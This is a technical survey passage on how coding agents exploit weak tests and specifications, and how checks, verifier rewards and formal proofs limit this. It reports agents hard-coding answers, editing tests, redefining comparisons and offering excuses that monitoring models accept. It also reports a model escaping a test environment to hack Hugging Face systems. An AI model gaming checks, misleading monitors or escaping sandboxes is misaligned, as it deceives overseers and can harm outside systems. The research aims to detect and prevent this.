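Small changes to the setup made a big difference. On contest problems with contradictory assertions, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, where the instructions were already strict, Zhong and colleagues gave agents a way to flag a faulty task and end the run. This cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Letting agents try again after a failed submission raised the average rate from 33% to 38%, though it also helped them solve slightly more of the unaltered tasks.

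All of these models date from 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to agents in late 2026.

### Shortcuts on solvable problems

Agents sometimes take shortcuts even when they could solve the problem honestly. For their benchmark EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues put each of 154 hard contest problems in a folder with its tests and the script that runs them, and let the agent edit everything. They held back up to ten tests per problem. Nine problems turned out to be ambiguous because their tests were unsound, either accepting only one of several valid answers or containing a mistake.

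The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems. A "heuristic" is a partial solution that happens to pass many of the tests, such as one that solves small inputs correctly and returns 0 for all large ones.

| Behaviour | GPT-5 in Codex | Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Changed the tests, 145 clear problems | 0 | 0 | 1 |
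| Heuristic, 145 clear problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but hard-coding rose sharply for all three agents. The rise makes sense because the accepted answer to some of the ambiguous problems is arbitrary, and no general program could find it. An over-strict specification can therefore cause reward hacking as well as reject good programs.

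Gabor and colleagues also checked how well held-out tests identify hacking. On the clear problems, nine submissions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Human reviewers classified two of these as hard-coding, three as heuristics, and four as honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other heuristics passed both the visible and the held-out tests. A language model that read the finished code did better on the clear problems, with one false alarm and no known misses, but the whole dataset contained only 12 cases of hacking.

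A May 2026 revision added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Across all the models, the rate of reward hacking showed no significant trend over time. It fell in successive reasoning models from Anthropic, but Gabor and colleagues caution that the hacking may have moved to tasks harder than those in their benchmark.

### The database that stopped storing values

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, November 2026) retells a story from a conference talk by Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed every test, but the database no longer stored data.

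*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, by Liu, Krentsel and colleagues in Stoica's group (2026), gives the first-hand account. Their system, Jitskit, uses coding agents to build key-value stores, which are databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, the agent's store was suddenly about six times as fast on one benchmark as its own earlier version. The gain surprised a human reviewer, who read the code.

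The benchmark computed each value from its key and a small seed. The agent used this to store only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculate the value whenever the benchmark read it, so all the data fitted in memory. The recalculated values matched what the benchmark had written, so the correctness checks passed. The database would have been useless for data that didn't follow the benchmark's formula.

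Krentsel and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, attribute this to two faults. The requirements didn't say that the database must keep arbitrary values, and the benchmark's values were predictable. They argue that fixing one fault would leave the other in place. This is clearly true of fixing only the requirements, because a written rule about arbitrary values changes nothing if every test uses predictable ones.

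Fixing the benchmark alone, however, would probably have caught this shortcut. The example specification in Liu and colleagues' paper already requires a read to return the last value written. There are 2¹²⁸ possible 16-byte seeds but 2⁸⁰⁰ possible 100-byte values, the size used in their main benchmark, so no formula can recover every value from a seed. The shortcut would therefore have failed the existing check if the values had been random. This is mostly an example of fitting the visible cases. Liu and colleagues recommend adding hidden randomness to the values in each run, along with tests that restart the database or limit its memory.

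In another of their cases, the keys in one real dataset were nearly consecutive whole numbers, and the agent used each key directly as a position in an array. This was fast, but it would return wrong answers for most other kinds of key. Liu and colleagues treat it as a hack, but note that the same code would be a legitimate optimisation if the user had such keys and the specification included this assumption.

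Jitskit now includes an auditor, an agent that periodically compares the code with the specification and writes new tests for any shortcuts it finds. When the researchers gave the same 18 specifications to plain Claude Code with the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, it took shortcuts on at least four of them. In one, it cut values short to fit a fixed space, and in another, it postponed part of the work until after the benchmark had stopped timing. Jitskit's databases passed all the correctness tests, including those the auditor had added. But Jitskit also has separate agents for planning and criticism, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the auditor.

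### Which checks stop which shortcuts

No single check stops all three kinds of shortcut.

| Check | Fitting the visible cases | Altering the check | Meeting the letter of a weak specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent can edit | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Read-only tests | Possible | Harder | Possible |
| Hidden tests | Much harder | Prevented while the agent can't reach them | Possible |
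| Fresh random inputs | Prevented if the agent can't predict them | Possible | Possible |
| A proof for every input | Prevented for the stated property | Possible unless the specification is locked | Possible |

Making tests read-only stops an agent from deleting or rewriting them, but the agent can still read the answers. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), for example, agents can't change the scoring program, but they can reach the correct answers to the public test set, and only the instructions forbid using them. The value GPT-5 created that compares as equal to any text also works with read-only tests, because it changes how the comparison behaves without touching the test file.

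Hiding the tests also hides the answers, as long as the agent can't get to them. In July 2026, according to Krentsel and colleagues, an OpenAI model working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped its test environment and reached the internet. It then broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the benchmark's solutions.

Testing on new random C programs would have exposed Codex's lookup table, since almost none of them would be in it. The tester could get the right output for each program by running GCC. But an agent whose "compiler" secretly called GCC would pass every such test. Only a rule against calling other compilers would exclude it, and someone would have to think of that rule and enforce it. Wider testing can also expose poor performance that a fixed benchmark misses. *AIChilles* (2026) describes a tool that searches for valid workloads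 on which an AI-optimised program does worse than the human-written original.

If a theorem allows arbitrary inputs, its proof covers all of them without generating any, so an agent cannot pass the check with a lookup table or a regenerated value. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a project in which agents repeatedly changed lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean, to make it faster. After each change, Lean rechecked a proof that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. The agents could try risky optimisations because a change that broke this guarantee would not pass. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust, though other libraries were faster.

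The agents in that project were under the same kind of pressure as the one that built the database, and the proof kept them from gaining speed by losing data. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original. A program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it and run extremely fast, so the developers also need to measure the size of the output.

An agent can also pass a proof-based check by editing the contract, so AxDafny checks the contract before it runs the verifier. If the contract is vacuous, the agent can pass without editing it.

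None of these checks can supply a requirement that nobody has written down. Reading the code sometimes reveals one, as it did for the database, and a language model can do some of that reading. But Zhong and colleagues found that models reading transcripts of successful cheating caught 86% to 89% of it on contest problems and only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. Some agents gave excuses that the monitoring model accepted. In one case, the task was to stop using an outdated setting in Django, but the altered test required that setting to take priority. The agent followed the test and justified its change as "backward compatibility".

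Another experiment by Zhong and colleagues provides the best evidence that changing the check reduces hacking. They kept the impossible SWE-bench tasks the same and changed only the agents' access to the tests. When the tests were hidden, the cheating rate fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. When the tests were read-only, agents did as well on the ordinary tasks as before. Cheating fell most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that had relied on editing the tests, though agents could still write special cases or redefine comparisons.

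That experiment varied who could read and edit the tests, and Zhao and colleagues varied how much the visible tests covered. Neither experiment compared tests with properties or proofs on the same tasks. The argument that these stronger checks reduce hacking is therefore based mainly on what they can logically rule out and on individual projects such as lean-zip, rather than on measured rates of hacking.

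## Training models on a verifier's verdict

Coding agents sometimes exploit a weak check while doing a task. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found that an agent had written a lookup table instead of a compiler. Developers also train models with checks to make them more likely to write programs that pass. A gap in a specification can do more damage during training, because the model may learn a habit from it and repeat it on other tasks.

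### From verdict to reward

Reinforcement learning gives each answer a model produces a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For chatbots, the reward often comes from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. For code, it can come from a verifier or a test suite, neither of which needs human ratings.

The studies below use versions of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each task, the model writes a group of K answers, and the checker gives each one a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

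Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a Dafny program and two of them verify. If the reward is 1 for a verified program and 0 for any other, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each verified program (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure about −0.6.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis (Tan, 2026), gives the chance that the model can learn from a group of K attempts as 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K, where each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. For groups of eight, this is about 99% when p is 0.5 but only about 8% when p is 0.01. The model therefore learns mostly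 from tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

### Contracts with easy answers

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write verified Dafny programs. The 618 training tasks and 265 held-out tasks were programming problems with Dafny contracts. A verified program earned a reward of 1, a program that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. The model also got 0 if it changed a precondition or postcondition or switched off verification, so it couldn't succeed by rewriting the contract.

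The average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan examined the saved answers to five of these tasks and found that they had become short and repetitive. One problem, about packing cowbells into boxes, had a contract that required only a non-negative result, so the model returned 0. Another asked for the remaining usable area of a farm, and its contract included a helper function that calculated the answer, so the model called that function.

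Only the first of these programs would disappoint a user. The second gives the right answer, but it gave the model no practice in working out an algorithm, which was the point of the training. The 0.1 reward for compiling also encouraged programs that compiled without proving anything. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from such shortcuts.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks in the larger benchmark these problems came from. The filter was meant to keep tasks whose contracts matched the problem, gave away little of the solution and weren't trivial. It kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from the original source. In a new training run on the filtered tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end.

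The formula helps explain why the cleaner tasks were harder to learn from. Suppose that on one task, 5% of the model's answers use a loophole and 1% solve the problem properly. The verifier accepts both, so the success rate is 6% and a group of eight answers has a 39% chance of carrying a signal. Closing the loophole makes the reward match the intended task more closely, but it cuts the success rate to 1% and the chance of a signal to 8%.

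In a third run, the model received Dafny's error messages and had up to four attempts at each task. By the end, it verified 31.1% of the held-out tasks. The thesis presents this as a rise from the previous run's final result of 9.7%, but the two runs differed in several ways.

| | Single attempt | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
| Attempts per task | 1 | Up to 4 |
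| What the score measures | Average reward, with partial credit for compiling | Share of tasks verified |
| Best score during training | 24.7% | 32.5% |
| Final score | 9.7% | 31.1% |

Much of the difference comes from the first model's decline late in training, since the models' best scores are much closer than their final ones. Tan also cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

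The error messages seem to have done little to help the model repair its proofs. Of 90 successes in the held-out logs, 87 came on the first attempt, before the model received any error message. After a failure, it often submitted almost empty code instead of fixing the proof.

The larger model's own score before training, 5.4% with up to four attempts, is a fairer baseline. Training clearly helped that model, but part of the gain came from learning the required output format. Formatting errors fell from about 70% of its held-out attempts to 1–2%. Measuring what feedback adds would require training the same model with four attempts but no error messages.

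### Rewarding a specification for what it rejects

Tan's model was given a contract to work with, whereas Huang and colleagues trained models to write the contract for an existing Dafny program, along with the loop invariants needed to prove it. A model rewarded only for passing verification could write `ensures true` every time. Their system, SpecRL, therefore also rewards completeness, which it estimates much as Lahiri does, by counting how many wrong answers a specification rejects.

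SpecRL gets the wrong answers by running the program on chosen inputs and having a language model propose plausible but incorrect outputs. A specification earns a reward of 0.05 if the system can extract it from the model's reply, another 0.15 if the program compiles with it, and 0.30 more if Dafny verifies the program. The last 0.50 depends on the share of wrong answers the specification rejects.

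In one example, a program returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The wrong answers are 14, 100 and 3 for the array [3,1,4,1,5], and 99 for the empty array. One specification covers only non-empty arrays and requires only that no element exceed the result. It rejects only the 3 and earns 0.625 in total. Another also requires the result to be in the array whenever the array is non-empty. It rejects all three wrong answers for [3,1,4,1,5] and earns 0.875. To earn the full 1, a specification must also reject 99 for the empty array.

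Trivial specifications such as `ensures true` earn no reward. Otherwise they would earn 0.50 for passing verification, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn only 0.20, and the model might settle on writing trivial specifications. The model also earns no reward if it changes the program or adds an `assume` statement. These rules catch only the obvious cases. For example, requiring the result to be at least −1 is almost as empty as `ensures true`, but it would probably still earn 0.50.

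Huang and colleagues tested the trained models on 232 longer programs based on contest problems. With one attempt per program, SpecRL raised the 7-billion-parameter model's completeness score from 18.2% to 24.3% and nearly doubled its verification rate, to 10.4%. GPT-5.1 scored 19.6% for completeness and had a verification rate of 11.1%. Better contracts probably helped verification because a method's proof depends on the contracts of the methods it calls.

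To see what each part of the reward contributed, the researchers removed one part at a time when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Removing the completeness reward lowered both verification and completeness, the latter from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the verification requirement raised completeness to 29.4%, but fewer of the model's programs passed verification than before the reinforcement learning. The easiest way to reject wrong answers is to reject almost everything, including right answers, and little in the reward discourages this without the verification requirement.

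SpecRL also did better than a reward that gave full credit to any specification Dafny could prove at least as strong as a reference specification. In one example, a program searched a list for a named item. The reference required only that the item exist if the program reported finding it, so a program that always answered "not found" would satisfy it. The model trained with the reference-based reward added a rule for the first item and got full credit. The model trained with SpecRL covered every position in the list, because rejecting more wrong answers continued to raise its reward.

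As with Lahiri's scores, the result depends on which wrong answers the system tries. The model also learns to describe any bugs in the existing program as intended behaviour.

### Training and choosing with tests

For ordinary software, the reward usually comes from tests. In the Berkeley dissertation *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, Jain (2026) counts any runnable check of a program's behaviour, including speed measurements, as an executable specification. One chapter describes DeepSWE, an agent trained on 4,500 software repair tasks. The reward was 1 if the finished code passed all the selected tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. About 200 training steps raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42%, without examples of successful repairs from a stronger model.

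An agent sometimes produced a working repair by luck, then kept making pointless changes until it ran out of time. Rewarding the whole attempt for its correct code would also reinforce the pointless changes. The researchers therefore trained only on attempts that the agent chose to submit, and ignored those that ran out of time, steps or context. In a test with a smaller model, training collapsed without this rule. Two other collections of tasks gave limited gains because the agent often failed every attempt at a task, and a group of attempts that all failed provided no training signal.

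A system can also use tests to choose among finished programs, without changing the model. Jain and collaborators had one agent write 26 repairs for each problem. A single attempt was right 34.4% of the time, but for 64.4% of the problems at least one of the 26 was right. A second agent wrote ten new tests for each problem. The system discarded repairs that broke more of the existing tests than others did, then chose the one that passed the most new tests. The chosen repair was right for 43.7% of the problems.

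On most problems, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished the best correct repair from the best incorrect one. Many didn't reproduce the bug, and others failed even the correct repair.

A small error rate also does more harm when there are many candidates to choose from. If only one of the 26 repairs is correct and the tests wrongly pass 5% of the others, an average of 1.25 wrong repairs will pass alongside the right one.

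The alternative was a model that read each agent's record of its work and judged whether the repair was correct. It reached 42.8%, but it gave a lot of weight to the agent's own comments, such as "Great! The fix works." Combining this judge with the tests raised the score to 51.0%, probably because the two made different mistakes. These agents date from 2025 and score poorly by current standards, but choosing between programs that pass the same tests is still a problem.

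### When the model outgrows the check

*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that no fixed reward stays reliable as a model improves. Every check only approximates what the user wants, and training pushes the model to exploit any difference between the two. The team wants checks that are practical to run at scale, faithful to the user's intent, and hard to exploit. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of the intent. Model judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and expert review is too slow for training.

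The team's experiments give this argument some support. The team took its training tasks from past changes to software on GitHub, and some of the tests checked behaviour unrelated to the written task. Filtering out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) also cites evidence that tests accept wrong solutions and reject right ones, and calls tests insufficient as rewards.

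Better tests wouldn't stop an agent from looking up the original repair, so the team added a monitor that checked the agent's commands during training and penalised suspicious ones, such as a search for the original code change. An agent periodically reviewed new attempts and added any recurring tricks to the monitor's list. The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench, with the total calculated from the other two rows.

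| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with no flagged behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with flagged behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Someone who looked only at the total would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. But the monitor also decided which attempts counted as clean, so some of those attempts may have used tricks it failed to recognise.

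Models also exploited rewards other than tests. When a judge scored web pages from their code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through each page in a browser avoided this problem.

The team also analysed conversations between its company's engineers and a coding assistant, using a model to classify the engineers' replies. Of the negative replies, 57% were about errors in carrying out the work and 21% were about misunderstood requests. Tests based on the same misunderstanding would not catch the second kind of error. Training on the engineers' reactions raised the score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same kind of data.

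These experiments show that particular checks can stop working as models improve, but not that every fixed check must fail. The paper cites Rice's theorem as further support, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. But a proof checker doesn't need to decide this for every program, because it can reject any program that comes without a valid proof.

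A sound verifier therefore keeps a model from earning the reward with a false proof, but it still rewards every program that satisfies the specification. In the earlier example, where 5% of answers used a loophole and 1% solved the problem properly, five out of six rewarded answers used the loophole. If training made all rewarded answers more likely by the same factor until every answer passed, the model would use the loophole five times out of six, each time with a valid proof. Someone would have to find the loophole and close it in the specification, because a better proof checker would still accept those proofs.

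## Errors that lie outside the specification

A program that passes a sound verifier does what its specification requires, provided the proof's assumptions are true. Errors can remain if the specification leaves out or misstates something the user wanted, or if the machine, the network or the tools don't behave as the proof assumed.

### Requirement gaps and model gaps

Krentsel and colleagues call a fault in the specification a *requirement gap* and a false assumption about the environment a *model gap*. They define both with six letters, shown here for a program that transfers money.

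| Letter | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The intent of the people the software is for | Move the right amount and keep the accounts private |
| R | The requirements that someone recorded | One balance falls by the amount and the other rises by it |
| W | The real world in which the program runs | A server with log files, a network and other users |
| M | The model of that world that the check assumes | Two account records in memory |
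| P | The program | The transfer function |
| E | The evaluator that accepts or rejects the program | Dafny |

A coding agent revises a program until it passes the executable specification. Passing shows at best that the program meets the stated requirements in a modeled environment, but the user wants it to do what they intend in the real world. The requirement gap is the difference between the stated requirements and the user's intent, and the model gap is the difference between the modeled environment and the real one.

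An *evaluation gap* also occurs when E accepts a program that violates R under M, for example when a test suite omits an input on which the program fails. A sound proof closes this gap, but it can't close the other two because it takes R and M as given.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in general, nobody can certify that those two gaps are closed. People often recognise unwanted behaviour only when they see it, so they can't write down every requirement in advance. And to prove that M leaves out nothing important, someone would need a complete description of W, which would be another model. There are narrow exceptions, such as an 8-bit adder whose only requirement is to output (x + y) mod 256. Both gaps can be closed for that property because there are just 65,536 pairs of inputs. Timing and power use would need their own requirements.

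### A verified transfer that leaks data

This Dafny method meets its contract:

```dafny
class Account {
  var owner: string
  var balance: nat
}

method Transfer(a: Account, b: Account, amount: nat)
  requires a != b && amount <= a.balance
  modifies a, b
  ensures a.balance == old(a.balance) - amount
  ensures b.balance == old(b.balance) + amount
{
  a.balance := a.balance - amount;
  b.balance := b.balance + amount;
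  print a.owner, " ", a.balance, "\n";
}
```

The postconditions determine both balances exactly, so the total stays constant. But the last line prints the owner's name and balance. On many servers, printed output goes to a log file that support staff or an outside company may be able to read. The contract doesn't forbid printing, and Dafny allows it in any method by default because it doesn't change any of the objects that Dafny's proofs describe.

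The contract also allows changes to more than the balances, because `modifies a, b` covers every field of both accounts. A version that gave the first account a new owner would verify too. Writing ``modifies a`balance, b`balance`` would prevent that.

A `modifies` clause is useful because nobody could list everything that a transfer must leave alone. But it protects only what M includes, and here M has no log or network. The user needs both a rule against disclosing account data and a model in which disclosure can happen. Dafny has an option that requires methods to declare any printing, but it wouldn't detect that an outside library sends the data by email. Running the program without network access would stop the email, with no proof needed, and Krentsel and colleagues recommend giving agent-written code only the access it needs.

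### A proof about unlimited integers

Searching a sorted list often requires finding the position halfway between two others, lo and hi. If 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, then (lo + hi) / 2 always lies between them, and Dafny can prove this for its unlimited integers. Suppose an agent rewrites the function in Java, whose ordinary integers stop at 2,147,483,647. If lo = 1,500,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, the correct sum of 3,500,000,000 is too large and wraps around to −794,967,296. The function then returns −397,483,648, which isn't a position in any list.

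The error was in M's treatment of the integers, not in the requirement. The formula lo + (hi − lo) / 2 avoids the problem because none of its steps produces a number larger than hi. A proof about unlimited integers gives no reason to prefer this formula, because the two formulas are always equal there.

The same kind of overflow occurred in code used by lean-zip, the compression program with a proof that decompression returns the original file. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that Claude fuzzed the program about 106 million times. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code but found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program then tries to read far more data into those 23 bytes than they can hold.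 A 156-byte archive that gave a false size could trigger this.

Claude also found a crash in lean-zip's archive header parser, which nobody had verified. The parser did not check the data size given in a header, so a header listing several exabytes made it run out of memory.

One remedy is to describe the machine's arithmetic accurately. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had agents copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean, using addition that wraps around at 2⁶⁴, as in the original C code. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

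### How agents widen the gaps

Both gaps are much older than coding agents, but Krentsel and colleagues argue that agents make them more dangerous. An agent can try far more programs than a person, and it learns more about what the evaluator rewards from each result. To make a program faster, for example, it might remove the locks that keep two threads from changing the same data at once. The evaluator will accept the result if M includes no workload in which the threads collide. An experienced programmer would probably keep the locks without being told to.

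Agents also invent requirements and assumptions. An agent that silently drops duplicate refund requests has added a business rule that nobody asked for. An agent that calls a nonexistent library function has made a false assumption about the environment. Krentsel and colleagues say that these inventions widen the gaps "from within". But they define R and M as what the check uses, so an invention changes R or M only if the agent writes it into the specification or the tests.

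Some evidence suggests that models describe real systems inaccurately. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a benchmark in which models write formal descriptions of existing software. The descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement, it essentially reproduced the specification in the original Raft paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd, so proving something about it would establish little about Etcd.

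People can also give an agent a false picture of its environment. According to Krentsel and colleagues, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude models had accessed real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a partner had misconfigured the environment, and the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

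If reviewing agents all work from the same R and M, adding more of them would not necessarily help. Krentsel and colleagues support their argument with individual cases and don't compare people and agents on the same tasks, so the size of the added risk is unknown.

### Limits of the 123-library proofs

Anthropic's published proofs for 123 open-source libraries are a good real example because their limits are explicit. Most of the conditions in the table below come from EconoTimes. The errors are hypothetical examples of what each condition leaves possible.

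| Condition | An error the proofs would not exclude | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 239 chosen entry points | A crash in a function that none of them calls | Requirement |
| No crash, memory error or failed assertion | A date reader that returns the wrong day | Requirement |
| Inputs under 64 MB | A 32-bit counter that overflows on a 5 GB file | Model |
| One thread | Two threads that change the same buffer at once | Model |
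| Everything linked into one file | A faulty version of another library, loaded when the program starts | Model |
| RISC-V processor | A fault that appears only in the x86 version | Model |
| Modelled Linux with a fixed amount of memory | A reply from the real Linux that the model doesn't allow | Model |

The same source code can behave differently on different processors. In C, whether the one-byte type `char` can be negative depends on the platform. By default it can on x86 Linux but not on RISC-V Linux. If a program uses a `char` from its input as an index into a 256-entry table, the byte 233 selects position 233 on RISC-V but position −23 on x86, which is outside the table. A proof about the RISC-V program would be valid, but the x86 version would still have the bug.

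OpenNET adds that the proofs don't cover abnormal hardware behavior. They also do little to rule out the logic bugs that Anthropic studied later, which rarely cause a crash. The guarantee is still useful because memory errors are a common route for attackers, and the proofs exclude them for every input that meets the conditions.

Keles thinks people should stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the verified properties. Even for proofs about compiled code, Keles considers the trusted base "still huge", since it includes the descriptions of the processor and Linux.

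Testing can show how well such a description matches reality. In the same project, according to OpenNET, Anthropic generated an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, so roughly 850 programs behaved differently. OpenNET says these were known edge cases. If the proof is valid, the differences must come from the formal description or from something else the proof assumes.

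### Bugs in verified distributed systems

The best-known study of bugs in verified software predates coding agents. *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three research systems that run across several computers. IronFleet and Verdi implement Paxos and Raft, respectively, which are protocols that let a group of servers agree on the order of requests even if some of them fail. The third, Chapar, is a key-value store.

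Jones (2017) posted the study's abstract in the mailing-list thread *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. The abstract reports 16 bugs found through code review and testing. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients, and others undermined the verification itself. Faria (2017) replied that the abstract might mislead by itself, and quoted more of the paper. Fonseca and colleagues had searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the verified protocols, but found none there.

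The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the *shim layer*, which is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. The auxiliary tools include scripts that run the verifier and report its results. A faulty script could report success when the verifier had found an error.

IronFleet's specification can leave a requirement gap because it doesn't guarantee that the servers carry out each request exactly once. If the network loses a reply, the client may send its request again, and a server that carried it out twice could still meet the specification. If the request were a bank transfer, the money would be sent twice. MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* use repeated requests to illustrate that a specification may guarantee too little or too much.

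It is harder to judge how many errors the proofs prevented. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) points out that none of the three verification projects reported any errors in the original protocols, so perhaps there were few to find. But programmers can introduce errors when they turn a sound protocol into code. In *finding bugs in raft implementations*, Antithesis describes bugs in ordinary implementations of Raft, even though Raft has a formal specification. Antithesis sells software testing, and nobody searched the verified and ordinary systems in the same way. Still, the clean result after eight months suggests the proofs kept such errors out of the verified code.

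### Requirements that no machine can check

Some requirements are hard to write as a formula. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, gives the example of a warning that must appear "in a prominent fashion" on every relevant form. A developer could require a minimum text size and contrast with the background, but a warning at the bottom of a long page could meet both requirements and go unseen. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. No formula defines a good seat, although guidelines and users' complaints help.

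Unlike some requirements, speed is easy to state. A user can require a page to load within 200 milliseconds, but the load time depends on the hardware, the network and the number of other users, so measuring it is usually more practical than proving that it will stay within the limit.

Matsakis, an engineer at Amazon, proposes that the agent write an *evidence file* for a requirement that no machine can check. The file explains why the agent thinks the program meets the requirement and lists the inputs the agent relied on, such as functions and tests. An automatic check runs on every change to the code. It can't assess the reasoning, but it verifies that the file exists and that the listed inputs haven't changed. If an input has changed, the check fails until the agent reconsiders the requirement.

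For the warning, the inputs might be the form and the stylesheet that sets its colours. If someone later turned the warning pale grey, the check would fail and an agent would have to look again. If the agent had listed only the form, the change would pass unnoticed. Matsakis's prototype, Habeas Codicem, reduces this risk by requiring the evidence to include any function or test labelled as belonging to the requirement. It also tells the agent to ask the user before editing a requirement.

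Matsakis hopes the scheme will act as a "correctness ratchet". Later agents can re-examine the recorded reasoning even if nothing has changed, and better models should find mistakes that earlier ones missed. This is plausible, but Matsakis gives no measurements. An agent can pass the check with a convincing but wrong explanation, and Zhong and colleagues found that monitoring models sometimes accepted such explanations. The scheme is therefore better at prompting a new review than at establishing that a requirement is met.

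Matsakis also gives reasons not to formalise everything that could be. Proofs take time, and people won't wait for one if a mistake would do less harm than the delay. Early in a project, a rough requirement can be more useful than a precise one, because finding out where it fails helps the team decide what they want.

### Specifications that go out of date

A correct specification can become wrong without anyone changing it. Suppose a shop's contract requires the total to be the net price plus 19% tax. On 1 July 2020, Germany cut its standard rate to 16% for six months. The shop's proof would have remained valid, but the program would have charged €119 instead of €116 for an item with a net price of €100. If an agent had corrected the rate in the code, the code would have failed verification. If the system also stopped agents from editing contracts, as AxDafny does, the agent could not have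 fixed the problem without a person's help.

A better contract would look up the rate by date in a table. It would stay correct after the change, but someone would have to keep the table up to date.

A model of the environment can also become outdated. Krentsel and colleagues describe a program for a graphics processor that runs correctly until a driver update leaves less memory available. They recommend recording each important assumption and having the running software monitor it. Here, the monitor could compare available memory with the amount the program needs and raise an alarm before the program fails.

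They call the wider process an *assurance–revision loop*. When the software misbehaves, the team saves the evidence and decides whether the fault lies in P, R, M or E. It corrects whichever is wrong, repeats the verification, and releases the new version gradually, with a way to undo it. Until the new version is released, isolation and limited access should keep any damage small. An agent should ask a person about cases that earlier decisions don't cover. For example, if it has handled thousands of refunds below $100, it should not approve its first refund of $1,000 or more without asking.

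Most of these measures are established engineering practice, but Krentsel and colleagues don't test how well the combination works with coding agents. The loop also needs people with the authority to decide what the software should do, and their time is limited. Recording a new rule after each failure creates more work. Krentsel and colleagues note that the rule collections in older expert systems became inconsistent and expensive to maintain, and agents can propose rules faster than people can check them.

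### When a short specification is a gain

Kleppmann proposes replacing code review with a proof, which is worthwhile if errors are easier to find in the specification than in the code. The main theorem about lean-zip, which is four lines long, is that decompressing a compressed input of less than 1 GB returns the original. A reader can judge that without knowing how compression works, whereas reviewing the code would take a specialist.

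The advantage is clearest when a requirement is wrong rather than missing, because a reader can then see the error in the specification. Every line of the `Transfer` contract is correct, so someone checking it will discover the leak only by thinking of log files or reading the code.

Even a visible error in a short text can be easy to miss. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a model had to formalise a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model wrote a one-line Lean theorem in which a single symbol, ℕ, makes x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is vacuous and Lean will accept a proof of it.

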